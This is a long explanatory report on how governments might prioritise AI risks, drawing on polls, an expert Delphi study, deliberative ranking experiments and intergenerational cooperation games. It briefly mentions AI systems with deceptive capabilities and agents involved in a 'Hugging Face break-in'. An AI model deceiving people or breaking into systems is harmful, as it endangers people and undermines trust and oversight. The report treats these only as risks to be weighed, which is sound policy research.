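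But even shared measures may cover only part of the problem. The Utah bill applied to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A program that scores loan applicants needs far less. A size limit makes sense for catastrophic risks, which people mostly expect from the most powerful systems, but it leaves out much of the software that drew complaints over the past decade.

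### Measures that force a choice

Some measures reduce one kind of risk but not the other. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from a model's training data, which may make the model fairer but, on some accounts of existential risk, would not make a far more powerful system easier to control. An engineer who spends a year filtering training data can't spend that year testing whether models resist being switched off.

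Other measures help with one risk and make the other worse. If a company releases a model for anyone to download and modify, outside researchers can examine it for bias and small firms can use it without depending on a few large ones. But if the model later turns out to help people make a pathogen, the company can't take it back.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, wants states to keep control of deepfakes, fraud and children's safety while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under his plan, the two kinds of risk would not compete for the same legislators' time. The plan would not decide whether anyone may release a downloadable model, because a model released in one state is available in all of them, so its benefits and dangers can't be assigned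 to different governments.

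## What surveys of the public and of experts show

Politicians choosing among such measures can consult opinion polls, and in the first half of 2026 pollsters asked Americans about AI almost every month. Respondents usually answer quickly and hear no opposing evidence, so polls show what people think before they deliberate. The answers also depend heavily on the question, with the share of Americans who appear to take extinction from AI seriously ranging from 4% to 70%.

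### What worries people

In February 2026, 63% of American adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In March, a slight majority told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought it was developing too fast.

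Polls about particular effects of AI show concern about privacy and jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. On job creation, 56% said it hurt and 21% said it helped. In May, YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026), and most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

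The pollsters chose the subjects in those surveys. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) instead used open questions, to which 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers between March 23 and April 3. When the firm asked how they felt about AI, their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. Present harms therefore seem to come to mind more readily than extinction.

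*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), one of the more detailed surveys, was published in June 2026 and reports answers that 2,519 people gave in October 2025. The University of Wisconsin–Madison supported the work with money from its alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research. Respondents rated how risky they thought AI would be for society, the average American and themselves on a five-point scale. One of the two highest ratings was chosen by 48.6% for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers about society. Many people apparently expect the harm to fall on others, so their priorities could depend on whether they are thinking about their own finances or about the country.

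Some polls come from campaigners. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters preferred regulatory guardrails on AI, both in ten closely contested House districts and in eight states with competitive Senate races, while 8% and 6% respectively preferred no regulation. The institute polled 2,830 people in January and 3,969 in February, all in these districts and states, so the figures don't describe the whole country. It exists to persuade policymakers and the public that AI needs oversight because superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and its sister organisation promotes legislation.

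Its purpose is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and Gallup (2026) provides some. Only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier. But a voter who wants guardrails may be thinking of audits for loan software, weapons tests for advanced models, or both, so the 81% figure doesn't show how those voters would divide the $100 million between ministries.

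### From 70% to 4%

In an earlier poll by the same institute, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is almost the wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement. Because the wording places AI risk "alongside" other priorities, respondents could agree without ranking any of them lower.

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. It estimated that 42% of all American adults would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. AI ranked below every other specific threat on the list, including an asteroid.

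Other polls from the same spring fall between these results. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports an Ipsos poll on whether AI threatens civilisation. YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause extinction but set no time frame, while Rethink Priorities asked about the next 10 and 50 years.

| What respondents had to do | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | AI Policy Institute | 70% agreed |
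| Say whether AI could threaten civilisation | Ipsos for Reuters | 61% said it could |
| Rate the likelihood of extinction from AI, with no date | YouGov | 44% said very or somewhat likely |
| Rate the likelihood within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% said at least moderately likely |
| Rate the likelihood within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% said at least moderately likely |
| Pick the likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI |

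One person could give the more worried answer to each of the first four questions and still choose nuclear war in the last without contradiction. The 4% is no truer a measure of concern than the 70%, because a forced choice records only each respondent's top choice. If every respondent had thought AI the second most likely cause of extinction, it would have scored zero. For setting priorities, though, questions that make people choose are more useful than questions that let them agree with everything.

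A 2026 poll shows the same gap within one group of people. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and Jain (2026) reports the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Of these voters, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter expected extinction without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

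It may be unfair to say they don't care. Some may expect extinction in the distant future or doubt that any government could prevent it. Others may have said "likely" without much thought, since in 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. The 6% also covers every reason for caring about AI, including present harms. Someone who fears losing her job to software might name the economy, rather than AI, as her main issue.

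### How much the wording matters

The Wisconsin researchers repeated their question about risk for generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. This time, 40.3% chose one of the two highest ratings for risk to society, eight points fewer than for AI in general. People may fear chatbots less than military programs and self-driving cars, which the researchers had mentioned when they described AI. But the published tables also label the top two ratings differently: "mostly risky" and "very risky" for AI in general, and "very risky" and "extremely risky" for generative AI. If respondents saw those labels, the wording alone might explain the gap.

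In a January 2023 poll by Monmouth University, 9% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, a Rethink Priorities poll put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities had let people choose from more degrees of good and harm. The samples also differed, and Rethink Priorities could not say which of these differences caused the gap. An assembly would start with a very different idea of public opinion depending on which poll it used.

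What people hear just before a question can also affect their answers. Slingshot Strategies told its respondents that the AI company Anthropic had refused to let the military use its system for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, then asked what they thought of AI in war. Most of the comments were hostile. It then told them that the military said it had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a speed impossible without it. This time the largest group approved. Slingshot Strategies attributes the change to asking a specific question instead of an abstract one. But the first question followed a company's objections and the second followed the military's account of its own success, and that difference may have affected the answers just as much.

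### A test of which warnings move people

Campaigners have studied these effects in order to use them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The four researchers, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, take existential risk seriously but argue that campaigns should begin with harms people already recognise. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to safety tests, outside audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe.

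Researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract the "least" choices from the "most" choices. If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as the most compelling 40 times and the least compelling 15 times, it scores +25. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

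This method makes people choose between harms, which shows differences that ordinary ratings hide. When people can say they are concerned about every harm, the levels of concern look nearly equal. An earlier Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Various polls have also found that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI.

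Some catastrophic risks ranked above some present harms. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people were more likely to reject those about inequality and mental health. The catastrophic theme that failed was extinction. Without one message that did especially badly, the mental health theme would have scored about zero. With only three messages on each theme, a differently worded warning about extinction might have done better or worse.

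Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate the result slightly. In their abstract, they call existential risk the weakest theme across all demographics, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. They suggest the theme was weak because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, though they acknowledge nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI.

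The test also did not measure what people would do. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Persuasiveness scores are an even weaker guide to how public money should be spent, since the least mobilising message could still describe the danger where spending would do the most good.

### Focus groups after a real incident

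*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the company Engagious, describes another search for persuasive arguments, this time in favour of safety rules. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29, and again on August 13 and 20. The published findings don't name a client.

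In the July script, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, details of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

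The comparison is a weak experiment because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, such as by admitting that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and doesn't say how many people took part. Still, an event could plausibly persuade people who distrust executives. All the polls above came before the break-in became public, so they may understate how seriously people now take catastrophic risks.

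The script dealt with jobs, children and privacy before it turned to catastrophe. Engagious expected listeners to believe in unfamiliar problems more readily after hearing about familiar ones. This is nearly the opposite of the distraction hypothesis, because attention to present harms would help make catastrophe credible. Organisers of a deliberation could also use this effect to influence the result. Sixty residents who hear a chief executive's warning may reach a different judgement from sixty who hear how the agents broke in, even if both groups hear only accurate information.

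### What 272 experts thought

Experts have ranked the risks in more detail than the public has. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

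For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm could mean 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and organisations added no further protections.

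The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The last column is for a scenario in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
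| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the list means very little. The list contains both false information, which is a familiar present harm, and dangerous capabilities, which include many of the abilities people fear in future systems. The experts did not favor either present or long-term risks as a group.

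False information made the list despite a much lower chance of catastrophe because average severity also counts lesser harms. For example, an expert who gives a risk a 20% chance of being catastrophic, 30% severe, 30% substantial, 15% minor and 5% negligible produces an average of 3.45. Another who answers 12%, 40%, 31%, 15% and 2% sees less chance of catastrophe but more of severe harm, and produces the same average.

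These averages treat the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as no larger than the step from "minor" to "substantial", so they are not expected values. If every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, catastrophes from dangerous capabilities would cause 215,000 expected deaths and those from false information 128,000, although the two risks have almost the same severity score. The ranking therefore understates a difference that would matter to an official who wanted to minimise expected deaths.

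A loss of $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe in this study, even if nobody dies, although COVID-19 cost the United States about 160 times as much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be much worse than a million deaths.

The 18 figures do not imply that a catastrophe is almost certain, because the risks overlap. If an AI system's dangerous capabilities helped somebody build a weapon, for example, that one event could count under several headings. Treating the risks as independent, with exactly a 10% chance each, would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but that calculation does not hold for overlapping risks. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

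### Which experts took part

Saeri and colleagues raise several doubts about their panel. Of the 826 invited people whose responses they could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other experts volunteered through a public form. People already alarmed about AI may be more willing to take part. Among the experts who gave their region, 79% came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the data or the interpretation.

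A bigger problem for the ranking is that different experts rated each risk. They chose the subjects they knew, so only 34 rated environmental harm, while 163 rated the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions. If weapons specialists are unusually worried about weapons, that risk will look worse than one whose specialists are calmer.

Another question partly avoids this problem. All the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and deliberate disinformation and surveillance at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so even the top risk received only about twice that. Experts' rankings, like the public's, depend on the question. Competition between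 developers and unintentional false information dropped out of the top five, and overreliance on AI, which ranked twentieth by severity, came eighth by concern.

Specialists may also be poor forecasters. The researchers note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In forecasting tournaments that asked about AI killing hundreds of millions of people by 2030, estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those figures don't refute the panel's, because they concern a far worse event, but they show how much the definition of "catastrophe" affects the estimates. The study also covers only five years, so someone who expects human-level AI around 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert does, would place most of the danger from such systems after that period.

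### Where the public and experts differ

The public worries most about jobs, privacy and children, while experts rank weapons, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power near the top. The two groups overlap more than these lists suggest, and both worry about misinformation. Experts did not place inequality and unemployment among their top five risks for severity, but they gave this risk an 11% chance of causing catastrophe even with practical measures in place. Only five risks exceeded 10% in that scenario, including environmental harm, which was also outside the top five for severity.

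The public is not always less worried than experts about catastrophe. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey in which American voters thought risks to society as a whole were both more likely and more damaging than AI experts did. In another large survey, the risks that most concerned AI researchers included misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, so experts do not worry only about extinction.

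Hatz and colleagues surveyed 1,028 local elected officials in 2022 and 2023. Most of these officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation over the coming decades. Many also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. So officials who control local budgets may need briefing as much as the sixty residents do.

Pollsters rarely ask experts and the public the same question, so most of the evidence can't be used to measure the gap between them. Voters say whether AI helps or hurts privacy, or which of four messages persuades them, while experts estimate the probability of different levels of harm by 2030. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents thought existential outcomes were less likely than present harms but about equally serious. Pollsters who asked only about likelihood or only about impact would have missed one of these findings. For a fair comparison,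 citizens and experts would need the same list of risks, definitions and amount of time to think.

### Why worry does not divide a budget

Even if both groups ranked the risks identically, a government could not use the rankings alone to decide how to split its $100 million, because they don't measure how much spending would reduce each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask what any protection would cost or which protections would work.

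Their scenario with practical measures comes closest. With these measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe falls by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, although the experts considered competition less likely to end in catastrophe. If the measures against each risk cost the same and the catastrophes were equally bad, the government would have no reason to prefer the risk with the higher starting probability. But the experts may have imagined quite different measures, and nobody estimated what they would cost. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, recommends stronger protections, enforceable rules and international coordination, but doesn't say how to divide money among the 24 risks.

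Public worry is an equally poor guide to spending. Participants in the first Engagious groups supported all six proposed policies, including incident reports and a way to shut AI systems down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They evidently had other reasons to want those protections, so a list of their fears would have poorly predicted which policies they supported.

Pollsters could ask about shares directly. Eom and colleagues similarly asked what percentage of future public debate about AI policy should concern science and what percentage the public's values. Respondents on average gave 57% to science and 42% to values, which suggests that Americans want expert evidence without leaving everything to experts. A poll could likewise ask people to divide $100 million between auditing loan software and testing advanced models. To answer well, respondents would need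 to know what each ministry already spends, what another $10 million would buy and how far forecasters disagree, and few people could learn all that in the time it takes to answer a poll.

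## Experiments on group decisions about risk and the future

Experimenters can give people much more time than pollsters can. In some studies, participants have spent most of a day reading about dangers and ranking them. In others, they have decided how much money to leave for later players. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, but it tests how well people can compare dangers that have little in common and give weight to people who have not been born, and the sixty residents would need to do both.

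### A ranking problem from 1987

For the 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems, such as pesticides, polluted air and leaking waste dumps. They compared the problems separately by cancer risk, other illnesses, ecological damage and economic losses, and did not merge the results into one list. The agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' estimates. Radon gas in homes, for example, ranked high for cancer but had received little attention. The report concluded that the agency too often considered each risk in isolation and reacted to political perceptions of it.

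Whether the loss of a wetland matters more than a few cases of cancer is a question of values, so experts could not have settled the whole ranking alone. Many American officials therefore tried to involve the public in comparing risks, with uneven results. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, found that the categories varied widely from one ranking to the next, the materials did little to help people compare risks, and nobody had checked whether a second group would reach the same result.

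### The Carnegie Mellon method

Florig and his colleagues developed a more systematic procedure at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It has five steps:

1. Experts choose the risks and define each one.
2. They choose the attributes that people need in order to compare the risks, such as average deaths per year or the quality of the scientific evidence.
3. They write a short summary sheet on each risk, with the same attributes in the same layout.
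4. Participants rank the risks alone, then as a group, then alone again.
5. Researchers check how consistent each person's rankings are and how far people agree.

The choice of categories can change the result. If the sheets treat fraud as one risk but divide loss of control over AI into three scenarios, each scenario will probably look smaller than loss of control would have as a single risk. The method's developers recommend categories that match the organisations responsible for managing the risks.

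Participants first rank the risks directly, then say which attributes matter most to them. To check for consistency, the researchers use those answers to calculate a second ranking for each person. Suppose someone ranks terrorist bombings above tornadoes but says she cares most about average yearly deaths, which are higher for tornadoes. Her calculated ranking may put tornadoes above bombings. She can then move tornadoes up, or she can decide that deliberate killing is worse than she had indicated and keep her original order.

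Florig and colleagues built a test case of 22 health and safety risks at an invented middle school. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) describes a later trial of the method with 218 risk managers. The managers' direct and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent, and they often ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered. However, the participants were all professionals, and because the school was invented, their rankings did not affect anyone's job or budget.

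### Twenty-six volunteers and ten disasters

The US Department of Homeland Security later funded a trial with members of the public. In autumn 2012, 26 people each attended one of three workshops, in Pittsburgh or in Santa Monica, California. They received $100 each for five or six hours. Participants ranked ten hazards to the whole country using four-page sheets that covered 17 attributes. The researchers had reviewed more than 400 reports and publications to prepare the sheets.

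| Hazard | Rank by expected deaths | Rank by participants' average final ranking | Range across the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu pandemic | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Hurricanes | 4 (tied) | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Tornadoes | 4 (tied) | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 2 | 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Terrorist bombing | 7 | 6 | 5 to 7 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 8 | 7 | 5 to 8 |
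| Oil spill | 9 | 8 | 7 to 8 |
| Anthrax attack | 6 | 9 | 9 to 10 |
| Cyberattack | 10 | 10 | 9 to 10 |

The participants' ranking was close to a ranking by expected deaths (a correlation of 0.83), but they put anthrax three places lower than its expected deaths would place it. They were also more worried about natural disasters than about terrorism, whereas four of the six dangers the department then treated as strategic involved terrorism and only one was a natural disaster. The department had little reason to change its strategy because of a ranking by 26 volunteers, most of whom had answered online advertisements. But the trial shows that ordinary people can rank very different hazards in a day and give reasons for the result.

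Nuclear terrorism was the exception, with one group ranking it first and another sixth. Individuals' rankings were spread almost evenly down the list. Some participants argued that only a state at war had ever used nuclear weapons. Others thought an attack would come eventually because weapons kept advancing. Participants could not settle the matter from the sheets, because the estimates for nuclear terrorism had the widest range of any hazard.

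Agreement generally rose over the day. The researchers measured agreement as the average correlation between every pair of participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Trial | First rankings | Final rankings |
|---|---|---|
| School risks, risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Homeland security, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Homeland security, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Homeland security, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
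| Environmental hazards, Chinese city | 0.29 | 0.70 |

The rise in group 2 could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes the Chinese trial, which had five groups of eight or nine people.

Agreement can grow because people learn or because they give in to the group. In the homeland security trial, everybody had read the sheets before the first ranking, so reading alone can't explain the rise in agreement. People's final rankings followed the group's ranking (coefficient 0.66) more closely than their own first ranking (0.36). But participants gave the sessions 5.2 out of 6 for encouraging different opinions, and their rankings matched the consequences described in the sheets at least as well at the end as at the beginning. That suggests some learning, although people may not notice when they are conforming.

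*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) points out that most evaluations of the deliberative method for ranking risks have examined one group's rankings at successive stages. This design can't show whether a simpler and cheaper procedure would have done as well. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the Department of Homeland Security adapted the method to rank threats that cross US borders, including terrorism, drugs, counterfeit goods and invasive species.

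### Voting to leave something behind

None of those rankings asked participants to give anything up. *Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 paper by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, describes a game that did. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for another five players, but if they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance that another will follow, so a game lasts five groups on average. As in real life, later players can't reward or punish earlier ones, which makes presentism hard to overcome.

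When players chose individually, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but the pools still collapsed. Only four of the 18 games that continued to a second group had a full pool left, and none did by the fourth group.

Hauser and colleagues then had each player vote on how much everyone should take, and gave all five the median amount. All 20 pools lasted to the end of their games. About 480 people played without voting and 370 with it.

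Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. Suppose fair players take 10 units and the others take 20. One greedy player then destroys the pool, so all five must be fair. If 68% of players are fair, the chance of that is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. A median vote needs only three fair players out of five, which has a chance of about 81%. Voting also changed behavior. Players no longer had to fear that others would take what they left, and the share of fair players rose to 88%, which raises the chance of a sustainable vote to nearly 99%.

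The vote worked only when it bound everyone. In another version, with 495 players, three members of each group had to take the median amount they voted for, while the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate 15 generations, and 84% of pools survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players. A country that restrains its own AI companies while companies elsewhere are unrestrained is in much the same position as those three players.

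Full voting held up fairly well in harder conditions. Cutting the chance of another generation by ten percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 5 points, and lowering the sustainable limit from 50 units to 40 reduced it by about 15. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) found that voting still helped when players did not know the exact limit (*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*).

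This is evidence for binding votes more than for deliberation. Players voted on a number, and voting succeeded because most of them already wanted to be fair. In a group with three selfish members, the same rule would have emptied the pool. Hauser and colleagues also compared 128 countries and report that more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies, after allowing for income, inequality, corruption and other factors, but countries differ in too many ways for this to prove much about voting.

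### A member who speaks for later generations

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) describes a game that students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan played in groups of three. Each group had ten minutes to discuss two options, choose one and divide the money. Option A paid the first group 3,600 yen and Option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. Each group would therefore earn 2,700 yen if every group chose B, but earnings would fall from 3,600 to 2,700 to 1,800 and so on if every group chose A.

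Kamijo and colleagues analysed the choices of 180 students in 60 groups, arranged in twelve chains of five groups each. In some groups, one member was assigned to negotiate on behalf of later groups. She still received whatever share of the money her own group gave her.

| | Without a future member | With a future member |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the sustainable option | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
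| Same, leaving out groups whose members were all generous by temperament | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 |
| Average length of discussion | 3.5 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

Besides adding their own votes, the future members influenced the other students in their groups. Compared with students in groups without a future member, these students made fewer arguments for taking the money, and more of them ended up in favour of the sustainable option (54% compared with 28%). Groups often choose more selfishly than individuals do, so it is encouraging that one person with an assigned role could make a group less selfish.

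The effective sample is smaller than the number of groups, because each group saw what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Within each chain, groups chose the sustainable option an average of 1.4 times out of five without a future member and 3 times out of five with one. The difference is still large, but it comes from only twelve chains. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have tried to please the professors who gave the instructions, and that players could see their successors in the waiting room. One person also has more influence in a group of three than they would in a group of sixty.

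The experiment shows that appointing a member to speak for later people can correct a group's bias towards the present when everyone agrees which option is better for those people, but it doesn't show how much weight they should get. Advocates usually win some support for their cause. A group deciding on an AI budget could just as well appoint a member to speak for claimants whose benefits have stopped, and might then give more priority to present harms.

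### Water pipes in Yahaba

Yahaba, a town in Iwate Prefecture in northern Japan, was the first municipality to use imaginary future generations in its own planning, according to RIETI's *Significance of emerging practices adopting “Imaginary Future Generations” (Ministry of the Future)*. The town had already held workshops on its water supply. Ritsuji Yoshioka, the official who ran them, had noticed that residents in surveys wanted lower water rates but also safe water that tasted good. Yoshioka (2019), in *Future Design Applied in the Town of Yahaba in Iwate Prefecture*, describes taking residents round the purification plants and letting them taste the water, so they would know what their rates paid for.

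In 2015 the town and a team of researchers began a plan that would run to 2060 (Kobayashi, *Future Design Research*). Over six months, four groups of about six residents worked on it, two planning as themselves and two as people of the future. The organisers asked the future groups to imagine travelling some 40 years ahead and living in the town at their present age. The present groups mostly extended services they already knew, such as care for children and the elderly, while the future groups thought more about what the town could become.

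Four groups are too few to separate the effect of the role from the personalities of some two dozen residents. Much of the published evidence also comes from people involved in the project. Yoshioka himself joined Hara, Kitakaji and others in studying later discussions in the town. *Toward a responsible exit from the research field* (Takahashi, Nakagawa and Saijo, 2024) has a lead author who works for the town and a co-author, Saijo, who first proposed imaginary future generations. Their findings may still be right, but independent replications would be more useful than further reports from Yahaba.

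Larger studies elsewhere have had mixed results. Researchers sent questionnaires to 2,000 randomly chosen households in Suita, Japan, and found that people accepted higher water rates more readily when they answered as a future generation. In Taiwan, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, randomly assigned half of their online respondents to answer questions about life in the future. Those respondents were 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax. But Kuo and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh in which the technique worked in the countryside but had little effect in the city, and another study in which it failed to increase donations to environmental groups.

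People also care about whose descendants will benefit. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments with a game like the one in Kochi. The first put 1,393 people in arbitrary groups, and the second, with 1,781 people, set Japan against China. Participants made more sustainable choices when future members of their own group would gain, and more selfish ones when the gains went to the other group. A national assembly that had learned to care about its own country's future generations might still give little weight to those of other countries, although an AI catastrophe could kill both.

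### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measures changes of mind about AI among people who attended an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superhuman AI that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and the study compares the answers of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after the event.

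| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |
| Confidence in own estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The jump in the median exaggerates the change. Respondents chose from seven bands, and the median moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by only about six points. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

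People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This suggests that the first good presentation people hear may greatly influence them, which is a reason to worry about the order of speakers at an assembly. Ten experts are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

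The audience cannot represent the public, because people chose to come. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 adults, 100 put the risk at 70% and the other 900 put it at 10%. The average is 16%. If 30% of the worried adults go to a talk on extinction but only 1% of the others do, the audience will contain 30 worried people and nine others, and their average will be 56%. That is three and a half times the town's average, though nobody has changed their mind. Something similar probably happened at Harvard. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median was 5% and mean 16.2%, although Kestin and Soares had also told their audience to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

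Self-selection affects how much the audience's views changed as well as where they started, because people who give up an evening to hear an argument may be more willing than others to accept it. About half of the audience did not complete both surveys, there was no comparison group, and some respondents may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. The surveys did not ask about present harms or money, so they can't show whether a more frightened audience would have divided a budget differently.

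### Group polarisation

The people at Harvard already leaned towards alarm when they arrived, and more strongly by the time they left. Psychologists have observed this kind of shift in discussion groups since the 1960s and call it group polarisation. For example, if six residents want on average to spend 60% of the $100 million on testing advanced models, they may want to spend 75% after an hour's discussion.

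There are two usual explanations. The first is that most of the arguments in such a group favour the side that most members already support. If five residents each know a different reason for testing models and the sixth knows one reason for auditing loan software, each of the five hears four new reasons for her own view and only one against it. The second is that people compare themselves with the others. A resident who thought she was more worried about AI than most may find that she is about average, and take a stronger position so that she is above average again.

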